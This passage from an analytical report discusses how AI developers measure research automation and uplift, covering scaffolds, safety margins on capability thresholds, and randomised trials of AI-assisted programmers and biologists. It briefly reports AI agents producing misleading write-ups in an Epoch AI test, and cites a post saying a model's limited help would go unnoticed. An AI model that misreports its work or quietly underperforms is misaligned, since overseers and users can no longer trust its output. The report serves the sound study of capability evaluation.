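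Differences in the human comparison also explain some of the gap. For each method worth publishing, many people have usually tried others that failed. Owen and Bye did not give a typical researcher the same 3,000 hours of chip time, and such a researcher might well have failed too. In TasteVal, by contrast, the models had to beat people who worked under the same limits.

### What a pass or a fail implies

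Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model has reached an automation threshold when the threshold covers a narrow job. If Google's threshold requires a model to replace only a team that tunes code for chips, a kernel score beyond 40 hours of human work is directly relevant. The same score is much weaker evidence that a model has reached Anthropic's threshold, which covers the whole research staff. Epoch AI's list of AI R&D tasks has more than sixty entries, so a suite of five or eight tasks leaves most of them untested.

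A model's failure can show that it couldn't replace a whole staff, if the skill it lacks is essential to their work. Research scientists have to recover from failed ideas, so the two rejected papers are good evidence that the models that wrote them could not have replaced Anthropic's scientists. The papers are weaker evidence about a stronger model, or about the same model with better scaffolding. This evidence also becomes outdated quickly when a measure of skill such as TasteVal's compute multiplier doubles every three months.

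Longer, more realistic tests are harder to saturate, but their cost rises fast. OpenRSI, a research project building tests from real model-development work, lists a pre-training task in which one run takes 18,432 H100 GPU-hours. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn paid, one attempt would cost about $46,000, not counting the cost of a human baseline. These tasks still use fixed automatic scoring, so they would test whether a model can do work at a realistic scale but not whether it can choose a goal.

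Whether a model passes or fails, these tests don't measure uplift, because they don't include human researchers. For example, the 51.9x score for speeding up training code doesn't show how much more researchers would produce. If they spend 2% of their time on that task and a model makes it instant, their output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 1.02x. Using the faster code would also save the company computing time, but the amount depends on how much its own code can still be improved.

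A model that fails when working alone can still make a researcher much more productive. The hypothetical model Y, for example, finished almost no tasks alone but more than doubled a researcher's output. The agents that produced the rejected papers did all the engineering without help, so a researcher who chose the direction and left the engineering to them might finish much sooner. Misleading write-ups like those in Epoch AI's test would reduce the gain, because the researcher would have to spend longer checking the work.

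Consistent with this pattern, models that could not invent a good training method alone were already working with people who could by the autumn. Owen and Bye published their results in October, while METR was examining the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic.

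## Setting the scaffolding, tools and compute

When a model working alone fails a test, the cause may be its scaffold, the software around it. In February 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on its chip-code task, where a 200x speedup counts as eight hours of expert work and 300x counts as 40 hours. The model's best speedup was 190x with Anthropic's standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour threshold, and 427x with an experimental scaffold, which exceeded the 40-hour threshold.

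Autonomy is therefore a property of the whole system of model, scaffolding, tools and computing power, and so is uplift. A researcher whose agent can read the company's code and start experiments on its cluster will gain more than a colleague who pastes code into a chat window, even if both use the same model.

A developer needs to fix the following settings before a test and report them with the result. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.

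| Setting | What to report | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Version, instructions and tools | It limits what the model can do and how it recovers from errors |
| Context length | Tokens the model can take into account at once | With a short limit, the model loses sight of earlier results |
| Parallel agents | Number of agents and attempts, and how the developer picks the best result | More attempts give more chances of success |
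| Spending per task | Tokens or dollars, including failed runs | A cap can end an attempt that would have succeeded |
| Wall-clock limit | Hours allowed | Long experiments do not fit into short tests |
| Internal access | Code, past results and chips available | Without them, the agent must rebuild what the staff already have |
| Human review | Who checked the work, when, and what they told the agent | A single hint can turn a failure into a success |

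### One model in different software

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The first scaffold was a simple loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. The second split the work among a planner, a worker and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before it started. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points.

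That figure leaves out runs that a software defect spoiled. If they count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop also had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the difference. Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the comparison, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds. This result does not support the prediction Starace made before collecting the data, that scaffolding would matter less as models improve.

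Results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, suggest the opposite. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while scores for the later Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The later models may need less help with this kind of work, or there may be few unsolved tasks left that a better scaffold could help them solve. A scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code scored 76.8%, almost as high as the best scaffold, which was far more complex.

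Commercial scaffolds do not always improve performance. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 did no better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in METR's simple scaffold, and GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex. Yet *AgencyBench* (2026) reports a 20.5% gain for Opus 4.5 from using Anthropic's software instead of a general-purpose scaffold. That comparison covered only ten scenarios, and METR's scaffold may have been better than the general-purpose one.

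In small comparisons, chance can also look like an effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one model's score rose from 11 to 13 tasks out of 15 (0.733 to 0.867) when it was rerun with nothing changed. The largest difference between scaffolds in the same experiment was four tasks.

Two scaffolds can also get the same score by solving different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% (32 of 39 tasks) in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so each scaffold succeeded on six tasks where the other failed. A developer that ran both and could recognise the right answer would solve 38 of the 39, or 97%. Some of those differences may be due to chance, but a developer could still benefit from them by attempting each task twice.

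*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that on some benchmarks, changing the scaffold can substantially change which models appear best. It recommends testing a model in several scaffolds or treating the model and scaffold together as the thing measured. For a threshold about what a model could do, the relevant result is the score with the best scaffold tested, because a company that wants faster research will not choose an average one.

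### Budgets, repeated attempts and human help

Scaffolding often affects token use more than success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40 between scaffolds, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. The effect varies by model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds.

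These differences matter for automation thresholds with a cost condition. Suppose a model can do a research staff's work for half the staff's cost, and most of that expense is tokens. In a scaffold that uses 40 times as many tokens, the same model would cost about 20 times as much as the staff and exceed Anthropic's limit of five times. A developer that tested only the wasteful scaffold would conclude that the model was far from the threshold.

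Time limits affect some models more than others. *PostTrainBench* (2026) measures how well agents can improve small language models through further training. Claude Opus 4.5's results stopped improving after about five hours, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max's were still improving at ten. Of the two, a five-hour limit would therefore understate only GPT-5.1 Codex Max's ability.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 30 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran every automated test 30 times and usually reported the best score. That is a sensible way to look for a dangerous ability if a reliable score can identify the best attempt. On an open research question, someone would have to read 30 papers to find the best one. By contrast, software that helped agents run experiments in parallel within one attempt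 made little difference in *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of AI research tasks.

None of these comparisons varies access to a company's internal code and clusters, which may be the most important setting for AI research. Several Anthropic staff thought Opus 4.6 had enough raw ability to do a junior researcher's work, but that its tools, scaffolding and awareness of context limited it.

Human review can make a system look more autonomous than it is. In one session that Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude Mythos Preview for a technical tutorial and caught four factual errors in it. The model could correct each error when the user questioned it, but it had not checked the claims before writing them. When the user asked for a "triple-check", it found four more bugs. Someone who saw only the corrected tutorial would not know that the corrections depended on a person knowing when to object. A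 test of autonomy should therefore record all human input, including short questions such as "are you sure?".

### The context-length mistake

A developer can also get a setting wrong without knowing it. The bug that Anthropic found while testing Mythos Preview gave models a context of 200,000 tokens by default, even when they could handle 1 million. On a long task, a model with the shorter context may lose track of experiments it has already run.

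When Anthropic reran its tests on Opus 4.6, the error on the forecasting task fell from 5.86 to 5.8, which still missed the 40-hour mark. The other scores it published exactly match the February ones, which is odd because results on these tests vary from run to run. Anthropic does not explain the match, but it may have kept the old score wherever the new one was no better.

The rerun suggests that 200,000 tokens were enough for these tasks, though they might not be enough for a project lasting months. The bug also did little harm, because Anthropic had based its decision about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of its staff. A year or two earlier, when a model's failure on a test could be the main reason for judging it safe, the same bug might have led to a wrong decision.

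*SWE-Bench Pro V2* contains a smaller example. Two of its scaffolds gave agents one version of a common program while the grader used another, and the mismatch crashed the grader in 13 trials. Developers can catch such faults by logging the limits and software each run actually used, instead of relying on the intended settings.

### Weak elicitation and slow adoption

Weak elicitation, such as a poor scaffold or a short context, makes a developer underestimate a model's autonomy. Uplift is also easy to underestimate, because people need time to reorganise their work around a new tool.

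In the earlier example, four engineers each write 15 pieces of code a week with AI, but their one reviewer can handle only 30, which limits uplift to 1.5x. If one engineer switches to reviewing, the other three write 45 pieces and the two reviewers can handle 60, so the team finishes 45 a week, compared with 20 without AI. Uplift rises to 2.25x, which crosses a 2x threshold, even though the people, model and scaffolding are the same.

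Better elicitation in a test would not have revealed this gain, and a test that cuts the model's context stays flawed however much practice the staff get. An engineer may be able to fix a scaffold in days, but a company may need months to move people between jobs, change its review rules and learn which work to delegate.

Adoption of coding agents was still growing in 2026. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic's own staff first got wide access to Mythos Preview on 24 February. The system card with the assessment of its effect on research came out on 7 April, so the assessment was based on about six weeks of use.

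In Anthropic's experience testing Claude Mythos 5 in biology, getting the best scientific results takes expertise in both the science and language models, and often repeated attempts. Performance falls quickly when the model is poorly steered. But tests can also overstate a model's usefulness, since Anthropic notes that AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-specified tests. For example, a scaffold that engineers have tuned to one benchmark may raise the score without making anyone's research faster.

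### When better scaffolding comes later

A model's weights can stay the same while the software around them improves. If a developer had set a threshold at 300x on the chip-code task, Opus 4.6 would have been below it with the standard scaffold and above it with the experimental one. A finding that a model is below a threshold therefore needs a safety margin, a retest date or both.

The margin depends on how much scaffolding might improve before the next test. The experimental scaffold multiplied the best speedup by about 2.25. To allow for another such gain, the developer would have to act at 300/2.25, or about 133x, and Opus 4.6 would already have triggered action at 190x. The same gain is much larger when measured in human time, because 190x represents slightly less than eight hours of work and 427x represents more than 40. If a developer had set its threshold in hours and allowed only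 for a factor of two, its margin would have been too small to cover that gain.

Google includes such a margin in its framework by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones. These are meant to warn that a model may reach a main threshold before the next full assessment. Google also tries to test models with the scaffolding and computing power that people are likely to use later, and may test more often if progress is using up the margin. But it ties full assessments to new versions of a model, so the framework does not clearly require one when only the scaffolding has improved.

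A retest date makes the margin easier to judge. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it made an aggressive projection of time horizons over the next six months and concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held. METR could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, and it relied partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation, but readers can see from the six-month limit when the conclusion needs renewing.

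The margin has to last until the next test. Anthropic has asked its staff whether three months of work on scaffolding could turn a model into a replacement for a junior researcher. Its risk reports come out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If six months pass without a new model prompting another assessment, a three-month margin covers only half that time. Some changes should also trigger an earlier test, such as a tenfold increase in spending per task or an agent's first access to the main research cluster.

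### The developer's own progress as evidence

Developers usually have to assume that somebody else will get more out of a model than they did in testing. A group that wants a biological weapon, for instance, might work on it for much longer than a developer's testers can. Google argues that AI research is an exception because, as a leading AI company, it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It may therefore use its own progress at accelerating research, in addition to tests, to judge how close a model is to its AI R&D thresholds.

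This is a good argument for elicitation. Google's researchers have internal code, large clusters and a strong incentive to make the models useful, and no short test reproduces those conditions. The evidence also fits Google's acceleration threshold, which depends on what has already happened. It fits the automation threshold less well, because a company that has never tried to run a research team without people can't tell from how fast its research is going whether a model could replace such a team.

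Anthropic similarly treats an unchanged pace of progress as good evidence that AI is not speeding it up. It treats a faster pace as a reason to investigate the cause, which might be more staff or chips.

An unchanged pace of progress is less reassuring when adoption is delayed. Google compares its effort with that of other groups, but the more important comparison may be with its own staff a year later, once they have reorganised their work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported early signs of acceleration but no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. By October, METR's team at Anthropic estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. The two assessments used different measures, so they do not strictly conflict, but a developer that waited for a clear doubling in its own records would have had little time to prepare.

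Rival firms are a problem because they put about as much effort into AI research as Google does. Even if none puts in more, the best of several companies will probably find a better way to use a given model than Google alone, much as the best of several researchers outscores a typical one. Rivals may also have better models. SiliconANGLE reported in August that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5, and Google's pace would not show how much such a model helps Anthropic's researchers.

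A less advanced company might gain more from a leading model than the model's own developer does. Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5's help with AI research reflected a similar worry. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the limits avoid accelerating those "most willing to violate these terms".

Google's pace may overstate what a thief could do with a stolen model, because the thief would lack Google's workflows at first. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* notes that most of the dangers it considers in this area involve well-resourced groups, which could build their own.

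Such a group might also be less careful. Suppose AI makes execution instant, while thinking and checking each still take 10% of the original project time. Google's researchers would work five times as fast as before. A thief who skipped the checks would work ten times as fast, at least until undetected mistakes set the project back.

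## What controlled trials of AI assistance have found

An uplift trial measures how much AI helps researchers more directly than an AI developer's pace of progress does. It randomly assigns people or tasks to two groups, one with an AI system and one without, and compares the results. Most of the trials relevant to AI research have tested programmers, and the best known found that AI slowed its participants down.

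### Random assignment and the choices it leaves open

Programmers who can use AI whenever they like may use it mainly for easy tasks, which would take less time even without AI. Randomly assigning each task to allow or forbid AI removes this bias. With enough tasks, the two groups are about equally difficult, so if the difference in time is too large to be chance, the AI must have caused it.

Researchers can randomly assign AI access by task or by person. If they assign it by task, every participant works both with and without AI, so differences in speed between people matter less and a small group may be enough. But participants can decide which tasks to submit. Assigning access by person avoids some of that problem but requires many more people, and those who dislike working without AI may refuse to join.

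Colleagues also affect each other's results. Suppose only two of the four engineers in the earlier example get AI, and their reviewer can still handle 30 pieces of code a week. The two with AI write 15 pieces each and the other two write five each, for a total of 40. If the reviewer gets through the same share of everyone's work, the engineers with AI each finish about 11 pieces and the others fewer than four. The trial would show a 3x uplift, but giving AI to all four would raise the team's output only from 20 pieces to 30, or 1.5x. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomization to fit how participants affect each other, which here would mean assigning whole teams.

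Trials can measure how long a fixed piece of work takes or the value of what people produce. Time is easier to measure, but the result depends on how the tasks are chosen. In a more extreme version of METR's example, an engineer divides the day equally between documents and code. If AI cuts each piece of code from five hours to one, while a document still takes an hour, uplift is 1.67x on the old mix of tasks and 3x on the new mix, which contains five times as much code. Under METR's assumptions about what the work is worth, the value of the engineer's output rises about 2.2x. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people take on only because AI has made it quick. A trial with many such tasks will overstate the gain.

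Researchers must also decide what the control group may use and enforce that rule. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials. The interviewees found it hard to keep control groups from using AI because so much everyday software now includes it, and models sometimes changed mid-study. If people in the control group use AI, the two groups become more alike and the measured effect shrinks.

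### METR's trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. AI was allowed for 136 tasks and not for the other 110, and tasks took about two hours each. When they could use AI, the developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For the other tasks they could use a search engine but no generative AI, including AI code completion.

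Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That is an uplift of 1/1.19, or about 0.84x. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts who knew the design but not the result also predicted cuts, of 38% among those in machine learning and 39% among those in economics.

The raw averages differed by 34%, but by the developers' own forecasts, the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. Correcting for this reduced the difference to 19%. The lower end of the interval is close to zero, so the result would not meet the standard in *Principles and Guidelines*, under which new causal claims should show a difference that chance alone would produce less than 0.5% of the time.

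Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
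- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

Screen recordings fit this account. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and checking. Cheating is an unlikely explanation, since only three of 54 recordings showed someone using AI when it was not allowed. Inexperience is harder to rule out. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but learning to delegate well may take longer.

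The METR researchers warn against applying the trial's result to other settings. Someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code might gain a lot from the same tools. The choice of tasks also limits what the trial can show. In the forum post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended tasks that were hard to describe neatly. AI might have helped more with these, so the trial may have overstated the slowdown even for early 2025.

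### The follow-up

That problem became much worse in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and younger projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, using newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code.

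The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are uplifts of about 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include no effect. METR wrote the first result as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time, and this has misled some readers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged, but the estimate had moved from a slowdown to a speedup.

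METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Those who expect the most from AI have the most to lose when tasks are randomly assigned to be done without it, so their absence lowers the estimate. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to decline.

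Between 30% and 50% of surveyed developers held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, which probably lowered the estimate too. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. If AI cuts five of them to one hour each and the other five to only 3.8 hours each, the total time falls from 40 hours to 24, an uplift of 1.67x. If the developer holds back the five tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial measures a fall from 20 hours to 19, an uplift of 1.05x.

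Some participants were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, only the quicker ones remain in the control group, which again makes AI look less useful.

Parallel work can distort the estimate in either direction. Suppose a developer starts an agent on one task and spends the next hour on another. If the developer records an hour for each, the trial counts one hour of work as two and understates the uplift. But if the second task was done without AI, and the developer kept interrupting it to look after the agent, the time without AI will look too long and the trial will overstate the uplift. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for developers who run several agents at once, who may also have the most to gain from AI.

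The gain could also look too large because some developers had shifted towards tasks that suit AI, so the time they saved may exceed the value they added. Others reported that the quality of their finished work differed with AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The trial would undervalue AI if developers wrote more tests with it, and overvalue it if they wrote worse code.

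METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound but only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown since early 2025. The size of that increase depends on the tasks developers left out, which nobody timed. Selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but a few tasks with a tenfold gain could outweigh many with none. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the new data suggest "material acceleration". That conclusion is plausible, but it relies heavily on what developers told METR about the work they left out.

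METR is considering several changes to its trials. Higher pay and shorter, more intense trials might persuade more people to accept random assignment. Setting the tasks in advance would stop people from holding any back, but would make the work less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

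### Differences between tasks and developers

The pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to look for signs of which kinds of tasks were missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a speedup of 6% for the whole sample. If the missing tasks were the ones AI helps with most, the speedup should also be larger on tasks where developers expected large savings. It was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%.

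TFD then made a rough correction by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing from the sample, and that the missing ones resembled those in the sample with the largest gains. This gives a speedup of about 20%, or an uplift of roughly 1.25x if the 20% means time saved.

The reanalysis makes METR's account of the bias more believable but doesn't establish how large the bias is. TFD gives no confidence intervals, and its one-hour cutoff was chosen partly because it produced a larger difference. The correction also assumes that the missing tasks resemble tasks in the sample. A task that falls from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, far more than any saving TFD estimated. TFD doesn't present its 20% figure as a best guess, and the figure isn't an upper limit.

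### Earlier trials, and one with a newer agent

Trials of older tools mostly found gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, finished 55.8% faster. Becker and colleagues object that the task is unlike most programming and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers. Participants in the Copilot experiment estimated their gain at only about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), so people can underestimate their uplift as well as overestimate it.

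The three field experiments with 4,867 developers, which found about 26% more completed work, had a more realistic setting but a weaker outcome measure. They counted pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for review. AI can raise that count without more work getting done if people split their changes into smaller bundles. Thomas (2026), in *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören*, puts the plausible range for the increase at roughly 6% to 46% and notes that the developers were using the 2022 and 2023 versions of Copilot. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing, which fits METR's first trial.

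Thomas also describes two smaller trials. At Google in 2024, 96 developers did the same assigned task, which took 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. A three-week trial with 106 developers at another large software company found no measurable change in their output or time, but three weeks is too short to rule out an effect. In that trial, 84% of the developers reported that AI had improved their daily work.

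*Life After Benchmark Saturation* includes a 2026 trial with a newer agent and tasks much closer to AI research. The trial tested how quickly people could rerun the code behind published papers and reproduce a result. Five of the paper's authors, all with master's degrees in data science, made 50 attempts on 20 papers, some of them award-winning work in machine learning. They used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 for half of the attempts. For the rest, they could search the web but could not read AI summaries of the search results.

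Attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long as those with AI. This probably understates the gain, because five of the 25 attempts without AI hit the three-hour limit, while none of those with AI did. The result meets the 0.5% standard that METR's first trial misses.

This trial avoided METR's worst problem, because the participants did not choose which papers to attempt with AI. But they had helped design the experiment and knew what it was measuring. The only way to check an attempt's answer was to compare it with the result in the paper, so the trial measures speed much better than quality. In 19 of the 25 attempts with AI, the agent did everything after a person had started it. Most of the recorded time was therefore time the agent spent working, and a researcher who did something else meanwhile would have gained more than 2.11x. For the same reason, the trial largely measured what the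 agent could do alone while a person stood by.

The table converts each result to uplift, although uplift in time and uplift in pull requests are not the same thing.

| Trial | What the coin flip assigned | Outcome | AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | People | Time on one simple task | Early Copilot | 2.3x |
| Three field experiments | People | Pull requests per week | Copilot, 2022–23 | 1.26x |
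| Google, 2024 | People | Time on one set task | Google's tools | 1.19x |
| METR, early 2025 | Tasks | Time on developers' own tasks | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.84x |
| METR, late 2025 | Tasks | Time on developers' own tasks | Newer tools, including agents | 1.22x returning, 1.04x new |
| *Life After Benchmark Saturation* | Papers | Time to reproduce a result | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 2.11x |

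The largest gains come from assigned tasks with a clear end, and the smallest from experienced people choosing their own work in code they know. The tools differ too much between trials for the table to show a trend over time. METR's ten returning developers are the closest thing to a repeated measurement, but their selection of tasks changed along with the tools.

### What this says about AI research

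METR's 2025 result is poor evidence about AI companies today, because the models are far out of date and the setting resembles only part of the work done there. Maintaining a company's main training code has a lot in common with what METR's developers did, but a scientist's short, throwaway program for one experiment is closer to the new projects where Becker and colleagues thought large gains were possible.

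Even a reliable result about programming would not apply directly to AI research, because AI researchers also wait for experiments to run. METR asked for tasks of at most two hours, which leaves out any experiment that runs for days. Suppose a project takes four days of coding, two days of deciding what to test and four days of waiting for experiments. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes eight days instead of ten, an uplift of 1.25x. If the researcher can fill the waiting time with other projects, only working time matters. It falls from six days to four, an uplift of 1.5x, but the company then needs enough chips to run 1.5 times as many experiments. A trial of AI research would have to record working time, elapsed time and computing time separately.

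The 2.11x gain in reproducing papers would also be smaller when measured across a whole job. If researchers spend 10% of their time reproducing papers, their total output would rise by only about 6%.

None of these trials measures how much AI helps people choose experiments. TasteVal isolates that skill, but it compares researchers with models and does not measure how well they do together, because Jaffe and Sherburn did not let people ask a model for advice on their choices.

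In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), twelve applied AI researchers, in three teams, had 100 minutes to produce a research paper with AI. They found it useful for reviewing earlier work, refining ideas and carrying out plans they had already specified, but had trouble reading, checking and combining everything it produced. The sprint had no control group and a far tighter deadline than normal research, so it doesn't provide an estimate of uplift. It does suggest that checking can become the slowest step in research, as it can in programming.

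Trials of individuals are likely to miss this, because someone else often checks the work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision, so the companies' software output rose by less than their coding productivity. The companies chose when to adopt the tools, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. But it covers the whole process from writing code to finishing software, and an AI developer that tested only its individual researchers would not see where in that process the gains were lost.

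## Running a trial with frontier researchers before release

The uplift trials most relevant to AI research have mainly tested programmers, whereas OpenAI's High level concerns what a model does for OpenAI's own researchers. No developer appears to have published a randomised trial of its research staff. In the few weeks before a release, a developer could probably run a trial that would detect a large uplift on tasks that take hours or days, but it could not measure how much a model speeds up a project that lasts for months.

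### Two precedents from biology

Trials in biology are further along because developers already try to find out before release whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. In summer 2025, Luca Righetti of METR and the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt basic laboratory tasks over eight weeks with either language models or only the internet. The models seemed to help with individual steps, but they made no significant difference to success across the three core tasks together, which surprised most experts.

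The trial described in Righetti's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (METR, 2026) cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, since a leading biology benchmark can cost just as much. Timing is also a problem, because developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and deploying it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

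Anthropic ran a much faster trial for the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours, spread over three days, to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors that would each have made the whole procedure fail. Protocols averaged 4.3 of these errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, but Anthropic does not say whether its lead over the Opus 4.6 group was significant. Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols without a biologist, and these averaged 4.0 errors.

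This trial was short because it ended with a written protocol that nobody had to make work in a laboratory. Even so, Anthropic had to run it on an earlier version of the model and relied on automated tests to show that the released version had similar abilities. In the same system card, Anthropic judges the model's effect on AI research by surveying staff instead of running a trial.

Recruiting for both trials was easier than it would be for a trial of frontier researchers (the people who build the most advanced models). Almost anyone without laboratory training can take part as a novice, novices are cheap to hire, and their tasks can be standard procedures with known answers. By contrast, few people do frontier AI research, most of them work for competing companies, and the problems that challenge them often have no known answer. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder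 for similar reasons. Paskov and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem in law, where a research team recruited students because practising lawyers cost too much.

### How many researchers a trial needs

The number of people a trial needs depends on how large an effect it has to detect and how much task times vary. Suppose the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of task time is 1, which means that a task one standard deviation above average takes about 2.7 times as long as a typical one. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real uplift (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of tasks in each arm, or group, is then

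*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln uplift)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For an uplift of 1.5x, the logarithm is about 0.405 and *n* is about 96.

If the developer randomises people instead of tasks, it needs more tasks, because one person's task times tend to be similar. If each person does ten tasks and the times of any two have a correlation of 0.2, the number of tasks needed per arm rises by a factor of 1 + (9 × 0.2) = 2.8, from 96 to about 270, or 27 people.

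| True uplift | Tasks per arm, randomising tasks | People per arm, randomising people with 10 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | about 472 | about 132 |
| 1.5x | about 96 | about 27 |
| 2x | about 33 | about 9 |

At the hypothetical company with 100 researchers, detecting a 1.5x speedup would require 54 of them. The trial would last four working weeks if each task took two days, or ten months if each task were a month-long project. Giving each person only one month-long project would shorten the trial to a month but require 192 people, almost twice the company's staff.

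Large effects are much easier to detect. Detecting a 4x uplift would take only about eight tasks per arm, though the formula is unreliable for such small numbers. Telling which side of a threshold a large uplift is on is harder. If the threshold is 4x and the true uplift is 3x, the developer needs about 190 tasks per arm, or about 53 people per arm if it randomises people, for an 80% chance of showing that the uplift is below the threshold. A quick trial could therefore show that AI helps a great deal without settling whether the uplift has crossed the developer's threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting biological and chemical tests of AI, recommends stating clearly what an uplift trial does and does not have enough power to detect.

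Researchers' estimates of how long each task will take can make a trial smaller. If the estimates explain half of the variation in task times, the developer needs only half as many tasks. But researchers have to make them before anyone knows which tasks will allow AI.

### Obstacles that more people would not remove

Many researchers would probably refuse to join a control group without AI. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and its 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. METR found that developers who used far less AI were also reluctant to work without it, and one compared doing so to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

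Their managers would have reason to object too. If AI makes people 1.5 times as productive, each person in the control group loses a third of their normal output. A control group of 27 people would lose 36 person-weeks of research over four weeks. With a higher uplift, each person loses more, but the trial needs fewer people to detect the effect, so the total loss is smaller.

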